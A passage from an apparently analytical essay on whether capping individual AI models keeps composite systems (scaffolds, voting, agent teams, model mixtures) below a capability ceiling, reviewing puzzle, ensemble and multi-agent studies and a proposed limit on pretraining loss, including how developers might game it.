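The steps in the Tower of Hanoi are about equally hard, but those in Checkers Jumping are not. In this puzzle, n red pieces and n blue pieces sit in a row with one gap between the two colours, and they must swap sides by sliding and jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on it in *LEAD*. They too gave the models the best strategy and banned tools. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 upwards it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting then selects the wrong answer at those moves, and no later call can detect the mistake because each call sees only the current position.

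| Pieces per colour | Moves | One answer per step | First answer to lead by three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The method that managed a million moves in one puzzle failed within 200 in another. The comparison leaves out MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious answers, but Pushkin and Abbé doubt the rule would catch mistakes the model makes confidently.

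The proposed remedy, LEAD, has the model plan eight moves ahead when several answers to a step disagree. The model plans both from the current position and from the one before it, and the scaffold discards any plan that contradicts the moves already made. The next move is then chosen by a vote among the remaining plans. Looking ahead sometimes exposes an error, because a wrong position leads to a contradiction a few moves later. A step can therefore be too small as well as too large. With 13 pieces per colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

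On the hard moves, which were not deep, the models mostly lost count in long blocks of identical pieces. o4-mini dropped a red piece, and GPT-5.2 added a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent this. The models also failed at largely different moves, so a mixture of models might get past more of them than any one model.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a more general theory of such systems. If checks at each level remove errors fast enough, the final error rate stays near zero however many levels there are. MAKER resembles these systems, but the theory doesn't cover it, because the theory studies checks that never certify a wrong answer, and a vote can certify one. Checkers Jumping shows how important this condition is.

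### Can all hard thinking be divided?

In both puzzles, people knew how to divide the work before the models started. A much stronger claim is that any hard thinking consists of small steps that a modest mind could take. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an idealised version of this in *Humans Consulting HCH* (HCH stands for the title itself). He asks the reader to imagine a person who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers exactly as that person would, and the person it imitates can also consult such a machine, and so on without end.

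The result is a tree of consultations in which the person at the top splits a question into smaller ones, each imitation splits its own question further, and the answers come back up. If everyone asks ten questions and the tree stops after six rounds, about 1.1 million copies contribute, and none needs to work for more than an hour. Christiano regards HCH as the best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a problematic one. A comment under the post adds that HCH is a target to approximate and that nobody could build it literally. The comment also says it is unclear whether any person given an hour per question would make HCH superintelligent, because that depends on whether thinking can be split up this way.

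With a capped model in place of the person, HCH becomes an argument that a ceiling on models cannot limit systems:

1. Any hard piece of thinking divides into steps at which a capped model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one.
2. Capped models can find that division without help from a more capable mind.
3. Votes or other checks can remove nearly all the remaining errors.
4. The answers combine into a solution at a cost that the operator can afford.
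5. So a system of capped models can do any hard thinking, including thinking far above the cap.

The million-step run supports the premises about errors and cost for one very uniform task, while Checkers Jumping shows that voting can fail when a few steps are hard. The premises about division are less certain. Every computation can be divided in one sense, because a processor carries it out as a long series of tiny operations. Meyerson and colleagues hope that problems can be usefully divided into steps larger than those operations, but they leave open whether every important problem has such a division that anyone could find. A division helps an operator only if the operator can find it, and the argument is circular if finding it requires the insight that the cap was meant to exclude.

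### People who each see one small part

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied when a group of people can do complex thinking if each of them sees very little of the problem. It called this work "factored cognition". Ought first had participants divide tasks and solve the pieces. By October 2019 it had switched to dividing the evaluation of an expert's work, with judges who could read only 650 characters. More than 60 people took part, for over 150 hours a week in total.

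In January 2020, Ought reported an experiment in which participants judged short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and decided whether it was valid. An argument for a false claim should have at least one step that looks implausible even in isolation. Ought could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones this way, but participants often disagreed about individual steps, and Ought judged the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

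This is weak evidence for or against the thesis. The material was simple and the division still caused trouble, but Ought expected larger trees, more varied kinds of evidence and better guidelines to improve the results, and supporters of factored cognition had never expected a handful of people to solve very hard problems this way. The disagreements reveal a difficulty that the puzzles don't have. Whether a move is legal doesn't depend on who checks it, but whether a sentence supports a claim about a film may depend on the rest of the review. When it does, more votes from people who can't see the rest won't help.

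*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a related experiment in which programmers took turns working on math problems. Each worked for about ten minutes and then passed the work on, instead of the work being divided in advance. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that split cleanly. It needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. But somebody first had to see that the problem needed such a test.

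### Facts that one mind must hold together

Some problems seem hard to divide because solving them requires connecting facts that look unimportant separately. The shop's billing fault was one of these. If one copy of the model examines the scheduled jobs and another the invoice code, each may report that its part works correctly. Neither has a reason to mention time zones, so the relevant fact never reaches the top of the tree. The single agent found the cause because it had both facts in its context at once.

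Planning poses a similar problem because one choice can conflict with another, as when a cheap hotel is far from the only available train. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that agents on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under several constraints, often satisfy most of the constraints but fail to produce a plan that meets them all. That alone does not prove that planning can't be split into steps, because an agent that meets each of ten independent constraints 90% of the time would meet all ten only 35% of the time.

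The tree can have other copies compare the parts directly instead of relying on a separate report from each. The shop's four thousand files make about 8 million pairs, and checking every pair would take a lot of computation but is possible. This works less well as the number of facts in the connection grows. A thousand facts make half a million pairs but about 8 trillion groups of five. A gradual search like AlphaEvolve's helps only if some of the five already look promising together. Otherwise, however many small steps the system takes, some part of it has to make a good guess about which facts belong together.

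A better reply is that the steps need not be tiny. HCH gives each person little time, and MAKER gives each call a single move, but a capped model may still have a context window of a million tokens, so an insight that needs fifty facts at once can fit inside one component. People also make discoveries that are too large to hold in mind at once by writing things down and returning to them, and a scaffold's external memory lets a model do the same. The objection therefore applies only to insights that are too large for any one component and cannot be broken up using notes, and it is hard to give a clear example of one.

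Even when all the relevant facts fit in a capped model's context window, the model still has to find the connection between them, and the cap may have limited that skill. At the top of the tree, the model has to choose the subquestions and decide which answers to use. It can get advice from a copy on both, but then it has to judge that advice. Splitting a task can make up for a short memory, limited time per call or a small random error rate, but it helps much less when the model has every relevant fact and still can't tell which ones matter.

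## Teams of copies and mixtures of different models

If one model misjudges a problem, an operator can ask several instead. These may be copies of the same model that vote, copies that discuss the problem before voting, or models from different developers. How much this helps depends largely on whether the models make different mistakes.

### A hundred votes that count as five

The optimistic case goes back to a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror is right more often than chance and jurors err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate with each added pair of jurors and approaches certainty. For example, if each juror is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If this held for copies of a language model, a cap on models would hardly limit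 systems on such questions, because a majority vote among enough copies of a model slightly better than chance would almost always be right.

Copies of one model don't err independently. Suppose the shop uses a model to judge whether refund requests are valid. On 70% of the requests, each copy is right 90% of the time. The other 30% involve a rule that the model tends to misread, so each copy is right only 20% of the time. A single copy is right on 69% of all requests. A majority vote of 101 independent jurors with that accuracy would almost never be wrong. But a majority vote of 101 copies is right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it is right on about 70% of all requests, one percentage point more than a single copy.

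Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent voters. Let r be the error correlation, which is 0 if two voters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. If v is the variance of one vote, the average of N independent votes has variance v/N. When every pair has correlation r, the variance is larger, v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. A group of independent voters would have this same variance if its size were

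N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, 100 copies count as 4.8 independent voters. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of copies counts as more than five. In the refund example, r is about 0.48, so the limit is about two.

The formula describes how much random variation a vote averages away, but it doesn't by itself give the vote's accuracy. It also doesn't apply to systems that use a reliable checker to pick answers, or to agents that each do a different part of the work, as many did in the Navier–Stokes run.

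### How often models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent voters. By the formula, no panel of similar models, however large, could count as more than about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

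The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94%. On two related datasets, the vote did worse than the best model, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. The problem may be less severe on other tasks, because people often disagree about these sentences, and some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

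In a much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. These percentages differ from r, which measures whether models fail on the same questions. But agreement on a wrong answer also makes a vote less reliable, because the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

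Models agreed more in their errors when they shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Faulty answer keys may partly explain this, since two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong. If the pattern is real, using the best model from each of several developers gives less variety than the number of developers suggests.

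### Copies that read each other's answers

In a debate, copies see one another's answers and may revise their own. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studies how this changes a team's effective size. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found over a century ago that people pulling a load together each pull less hard than alone.

The earlier formula treats r as fixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna let it change with the size of the team, as r = cN^(−β), which gives an effective size of

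N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

Here c sets the overall level of correlation, and β describes how quickly correlation falls as the team grows. If β is 0, correlation never falls, and the effective size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly, roughly as N^β/c. The effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only if β is at least 1.

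The experiments used teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer in two further rounds. The main measure was the variety of answers, with a team split evenly between two answers counting as two. When copies debated, β was close to 0 on all three tests. Teams that mixed three small models from different developers also had a limit, but a higher one.

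| Test | Limit for copies of one model | Limit for a mix of three models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice, many subjects) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic word problems) | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 1.2 | 1.8 |

On the word problems, copies that reread only their own earlier answers kept far more variety. Their β was about 0.25, and 30 of them counted as about six. The loss of variety in a debate depended roughly on the number of peers each agent read multiplied by the number of rounds, so reading four peers once had about the same effect as reading one peer four times.

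More variety didn't mean more correct answers. Accuracy on the word problems rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28%, about equally with debate and with solitary rereading. When the agents saw answers to unrelated questions instead of their peers' answers, variety changed much as it did with solitary rereading. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the gain usually credited to debate comes from answering the question again. An operator could get that gain by giving one model a second attempt.

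Copies of stronger models varied even less. On both multiple-choice tests, the limit on effective team size was close to one for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and for a small model trained to reason at length. A trial with up to five agents predicted the effective size of larger teams to within 5% to 12% on average, so a tester could estimate this limit without running a large team. The agents in all these teams had identical roles and no tools, so the results leave out most of what makes an agent team useful in practice.

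### Teams and single agents with the same tools

The most thorough comparison of working agent teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. Single agents and teams had the same tools, task prompts and total number of reasoning tokens.

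The five structures were a single agent, independent agents whose outputs a program simply joined, an orchestrator directing other agents, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and some direct discussion among the agents. The table gives average success rates for three of the structures. Some figures for independent agents are calculated from reported percentage changes.

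| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analysing companies) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (work through typed commands) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

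Debating agents did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks (66%) and web search (35%). Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change from using a team was practically zero.

The records of individual runs suggest why results in finance and Minecraft differed so much. For a question about a merger, one agent could read regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its tokens on messages about this work.

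Coordination also took more turns as teams grew. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with an orchestrator about 28 and a hybrid team about 44. Kim, Gu and colleagues extrapolate that a team of ten would take about 157. With a fixed budget, that leaves each agent little for its own reasoning, and the researchers put the practical limit at three or four agents. Yubin Kim told VentureBeat that the limit was "a current constraint, not a permanent ceiling", and suggested that agents could send fewer messages or work in nested groups.

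### The 45% threshold

The best-known result of the study is a threshold. Once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark, adding agents tends to bring no gain or to make things worse. The figure comes from a regression, a statistical fit that relates success to 19 features of the model, task and team. Let z be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The fitted effect of adding agents is then proportional to

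0.040 − 0.236z

This is positive for low scores, negative for high ones, and zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. That break-even point is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number, −0.074 to 0.155, would by itself allow a break-even point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, but their own checks give it weaker support. When they accounted for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks, the single-agent score still reliably predicted overall success. However, the term that expresses the threshold, which measures how the single-agent score changes the benefit of extra agents, was no longer a reliable predictor (p rose from 0.004 to 0.105).

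New benchmarks provide a more direct test of the threshold. Kim and Liu (2026) summarised the first version of the study in January, in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. That version had 180 configurations and already included the threshold. The later version added software repair and terminal tasks, and the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each score was based on only 20 tasks, with an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. Chance alone would produce some of the predicted pattern, because any team looks better by comparison when the single agent scores low through bad luck.

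The regression's overall fit is modest. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on configurations left out of the fitting, or 41% with a better measure of the models' ability. A much simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. The full regression picked the best structure for 87% of the left-out configurations. But when the researchers tried it on three newer models, it incorrectly predicted for each one that the hybrid structure would be best.

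The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), accordingly presents the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". In a clear exception among the finance results, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, but 79% under an orchestrator. Xin Liu, a co-author, told VentureBeat that teams remain valuable for tasks that divide naturally, however capable the model is.

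For judging whether teams can exceed a cap, the token budget is a more important limitation than the fit. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens on average, whereas an operator determined to exceed a cap could use millions. The study therefore measures whether a team makes better use of a small budget, and it can't show how far a team could get with a large one. Even with equal budgets, teams took several times as many turns and could use them for more searches, which may explain part of the finance gain.

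### How capable a model must be for teamwork to help

Two studies from mid-2026 found that a model can be too weak for a team of copies to help. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), up to eight copies of a model spoke in turn for three rounds. Each could read everything said so far, and the first speaker then wrote the final answer. The researchers counted teamwork as successful if teams of at least two different sizes matched or beat a single agent. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed this test. Models with 70 or 72 billion could gain from a few extra agents, but their accuracy fell again as the team grew.

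Longer conversations alone don't explain the fall. When filler text was added to hold the total length constant, Qwen2.5-72B's score in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then dropped to 65% with eight. These figures come from 17 questions asked three times each, so four agents gave six more correct answers out of 51 than two did. The general pattern is more reliable than any one peak because it recurs across models and subjects.

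In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave agents different jobs. Their smallest team had one agent to solve the task, one to test the solution and send it back if necessary, and one to write a summary. Larger teams added agents that explored the computer first, planned the work or gave final approval. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5-mini improved with each step from one agent to five, while costs rose roughly in proportion. Performance fell with seven agents, partly because runs exceeded the time limit. The researchers conclude that larger teams improve accuracy only if the model is above some minimum ability. They compared team sizes with only two models, GPT-5-mini and the weaker GPT-5-nano, so their results can suggest that a minimum exists but not where it is.

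GPT-5-mini's improvement in Sander and colleagues' study contrasts with the Terminal-Bench results of Kim, Gu and colleagues, whose orchestrated teams did worse than single agents. The two studies used different budgets. Sander and colleagues' agents also worked one after another with a tester in the loop, so a team's structure may matter as much as its members' ability.

General ability doesn't guarantee that models work well together. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test of eight models in which every agent was told to help the others and lost nothing by doing so. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Both results suggest that the minimum for useful teamwork depends partly on skills that ordinary benchmarks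 don't measure.

### Where a capped model would fall

Together, these studies suggest that teams help most in a middle band of ability. A very weak model can't make use of the other models' work, and a model that already succeeds at most tasks has little to gain from it. The middle band is an inference, because no study has tested both ends with one set of models and tasks. The ends also refer to different quantities, general ability for the lower end and success rate at a particular kind of task for the upper.

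Suppose a regulator caps models at a level where they succeed at some dangerous task 30% of the time instead of 70%. The cap moves the model from above the 45% threshold to below it, where extra agents may help. If the developer meets the cap by removing knowledge of one subject, the model may still be able to plan, divide work and read other agents' reports. A model that coordinates well but usually fails at the task alone is the most likely to benefit from a team. A cap that lowered all of the model's abilities could instead push it below the minimum needed to benefit from a team, but probably only if the cap were far stricter than current proposals, because the models that failed in these studies were small.

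If a regulator set a ceiling of 50% on the finance benchmark, the average single agent would comply at 35%, but the average team with an orchestrator would exceed it at 63%. Google's models went from 28% alone to 74% in such teams. The regulator would have to allow for these gains when setting a ceiling on finance, but not on Minecraft planning, where all the tested teams did worse than one agent. A low success rate for single agents is therefore not enough to make a team useful. The task must also divide into parts that agents can do at the same time.

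The three newer models on which Kim, Gu and colleagues tried their regression offer a small further hint that teams can remove most of the difference between models. In web search, the models succeeded 45%, 36% and 34% of the time alone, but their best teams all reached between 48% and 50%. If this happened more widely, a cap that separated permitted from forbidden models by their individual scores would separate the systems built on them much less well.

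### When weaker members drag a team down

A mixture of different models has an advantage over a team of copies because its members' errors are less alike, but some members are usually worse than others. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time votes with two models that are each right 60% of the time, and all errors are independent. The majority is right only 74% of the time, so the strong model would do better alone. If the two weaker models were each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 83% of the time. A mixture that votes therefore needs members of fairly similar ability, and their abilities must be even closer if their errors are correlated.

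Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web search, most pairing a strong model with a weaker one. In the seven teams with an orchestrator, accuracy averaged 12.6 points below that of a team made only of the stronger model. A team in which GPT-5 directed copies of GPT-5-nano scored 19%, compared with 34% for a team made entirely of GPT-5. Reversing the roles gave 21%. Teams with a weak orchestrator and strong agents generally did slightly better than the reverse, presumably because the agents do the searching.

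The six mixed teams that debated as equals did better, averaging 2 points above the strong model's own team. Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute most of this to the stronger member. Their results for the Claude models are hard to interpret, because a mixed team was well ahead of the strong model's team in one comparison and slightly behind it in another. Even without those results, the evidence suggests that an orchestrator can't reliably make up for weak agents.

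### Sending each question to the right model

Instead of voting, a system can use each model only where it is strong, as in the earlier example of one model for coding and another for chemistry. *Team of Thoughts* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with seven models. Before the main test, every model answers sample questions and writes a short profile of its strengths and weaknesses based on its scores. The researchers also test which model is best as the orchestrator, which combines the others' answers, because the best solver isn't always the best orchestrator. They chose DeepSeek V3.2 for mathematics and GPT-5 mini for programming. For each question, the orchestrator reads the profiles, calls two models at a time as tools, and forms a final answer from their replies.

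| Test | Best single model | Team-of-Thoughts | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 94.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 94.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 96.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 84.4% | 85.9% | 100% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 76.5% | 77.9% | 90.5% |

The system scored 1.3 to 1.5 points higher than its best member on four of the five tests, and lower on HumanEval+. On the AIME tests, which have 30 questions a year, the gain is less than half a question per run. Wong and colleagues emphasise larger improvements, such as 96% against 80% on AIME 2024, but these are over a team of copies playing different roles. When every system could make five attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem, DeepSeek V3.2 alone did slightly better than the team.

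The last column of the table shows the score of an oracle that always picks the right model. On LiveCodeBench, Team-of-Thoughts captured about a tenth of the possible gain over the best single model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, obtained a similar result with 15 models and several kinds of router. The best router captured 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini, acting as the router with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

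Chen also measured the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A router or a vote must fail on these questions, as the oracle does. Among 67 models from 21 providers, that share was 5.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from the models' pairwise correlations.

Pairwise correlations can't determine the share of questions that all the models fail. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and knowing that one is wrong reveals nothing about any other single model. If the number of wrong models on each question is always even, all three are never wrong together. If it is always odd, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, even though the pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. A regulator who wants to know what a router could achieve therefore has to test the models on the same questions and count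 the ones that all of them fail. That count doesn't set a limit for a system that combines parts of different models' answers, such as a plan from one and a calculation from another.

These small gains come from a market without a cap, where an operator who wants a better result can buy the strongest model. A cap would take away that option, and developers would have a reason to bring their models as close to the cap as the rules allow. Operators could then choose among many models of similar ability, which is when mixtures are most likely to help. These models' errors might also differ more than those of today's best models, if Kim, Garg and colleagues are right that errors become more alike as accuracy rises. But developers who train on similar data to meet the same limit may produce models with the same gaps, which a mixture of those models couldn't fill.

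## Whether a ceiling on models is enough

Depending on the task, a composite system may do worse than its best component, do slightly better, or succeed almost every time where the component almost always fails. A regulator might still prefer to cap only the models and ignore the software around them. The case for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training is the step that regulators can control.
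2. The headroom above a trained model is limited, and testers can estimate it.
3. So a cap on models that lies below the feared level by at least the headroom keeps every system under the ceiling.

Regulators have few frontier training runs to watch, because each one needs a large data centre and a company that can pay for it. But a single programmer can build a scaffold, perhaps in an afternoon. Training is also the last chance to stop an open-weight model, because once people have downloaded the weights, regulators cannot recall them or see what people connect them to.

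To keep systems at or below a ceiling C, a regulator would cap models at C − h, where h is the largest headroom. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added between 5.5 and 10.8 points to the models' scores, so a regulator who wanted no system above 65% might cap models at 54%. This works only if the cap covers everything in training that makes a model more capable and a usable value of h exists.

### A limit on pretraining loss

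On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki gives one example of a milestone, a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki doesn't say what the limit should be, but expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

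OpenAI is already close to that range. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

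Loss has several advantages as a limit. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models have reached top scores on ordinary tests. A low loss can also be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, while it is still easy to stop.

Comparing models from different companies is harder. Loss is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose the −log p values for a passage add up to 1,000. A model that reads the passage as 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.0, while a model that predicts the passage equally well but reads it as 1,250 tokens has a loss of 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing raw losses would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI also measures loss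 on code from its own private codebase. These differences probably account for most of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and the 0.237 that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2, a model of similar ability. Both can be fixed by adjusting for token counts and measuring loss on a shared text supplied by an outside body.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

A more serious objection is that pretraining is only part of training. Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's losses and scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures 机器之心 took from the reply. Losses are comparable only within each company.

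| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, yet the last scores more than 10 points above the first. Most of these differences come from later training, especially reinforcement learning, so they don't measure what orchestration adds. An operator who puts o3 in a scaffold or a team starts from o3's score of 149, and any gain from composition is added to that.

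*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that planned AI laws mostly assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI's record since then supports this warning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the company's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress in that time came after pretraining. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have blocked very little of that progress.

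Pachocki could reply that this has changed. Pretraining at OpenAI has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and a limit would now hold back something that matters. However, the rise in capability scores has sped up less than the fall in loss, so a regulator can't use a fixed rate to convert a limit on loss into a limit on capability.

### How much a fixed loss slows progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would improve if pretraining loss stopped falling. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, meaning the model as it was after pretraining, in a way that doesn't depend on how it splits text into tokens. A simple equation was then fitted to the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

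score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here c is the number of points models gain per year when the loss stays the same. Ivanov found c to be 6.9 (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The equation fits well (R² of 0.90), and the result hardly depends on whether the test text is code, web pages or other material.

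If the estimate also holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Suppose a regulator sets the limit so that the best permitted model is 10 index points below a dangerous level. At 6.9 points a year, models that comply would reach that level in about 17 months, even if scaffolds added nothing beyond what the index already reflects.

Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under an actual cap, and it could be too high or too low. The developers in the sample were free to improve both pretraining and later training. Under a limit on loss, they would put more money and staff into later training, which could make c larger. But later training may depend on better base models, in which case c would shrink as developers ran out of ways to improve the old ones.

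Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, consider a worse possibility in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could most likely build even more capable AI despite the limit. If they are right, a limit on pre-training loss leaves the more important part of training unrestricted.

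### Raising the loss on purpose

Developers could also technically comply with a cap while still building a very capable model. Larsen and colleagues give the example of such a model that never writes the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite on any text that contains the letter, so it would satisfy any cap that sets a minimum loss.

In a subtler version, a developer alters a model so that it gives every correct token 90% of the probability it otherwise would, and spreads the rest over nonsense. Its loss rises by −log 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then score 0.785 and look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer could restore its full performance by removing the nonsense before use. An auditor with access to the model would probably notice this trick, but according to 机器之心, Kaplan lists changes harder to classify as cheating,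 such as a different schedule for the last part of training or a training objective other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it worse. To get a worse score on a test of the finished model, however, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, aside from deliberate sabotage of the score on a known text. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They concede that a company might have good reasons to train in an unusual way, which could make it unclear whether the company was gaming the limit.

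Even a limit that developers follow honestly creates what these writers call an overhang, progress that builds up during a restriction and takes effect when it ends. Researchers would keep finding better ways to train models but could not fully use them. Someone could steal these methods, or their company could apply them all at once after the limit was lifted or broken. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, and that this overhang does harm overall only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

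They think a limit on loss would be good but less good than other ways of slowing AI, and they would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. They also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one. Their support is for slowing AI, which can succeed without keeping systems below a fixed level. To keep systems below a fixed level, regulators would have to cap the finished model after all its training. Kaplan favours something close to this, with loss as an early warning alongside tests of the finished model. The premise about training is much stronger when applied to the finished model, because the same few companies also do most of the later training.

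Anyone who holds the weights of an open model can train it further, and Davidson and colleagues found that some later training costs little. A cap on finished models therefore limits the model a developer releases more firmly than the one an operator ends up with.

### One margin for every task

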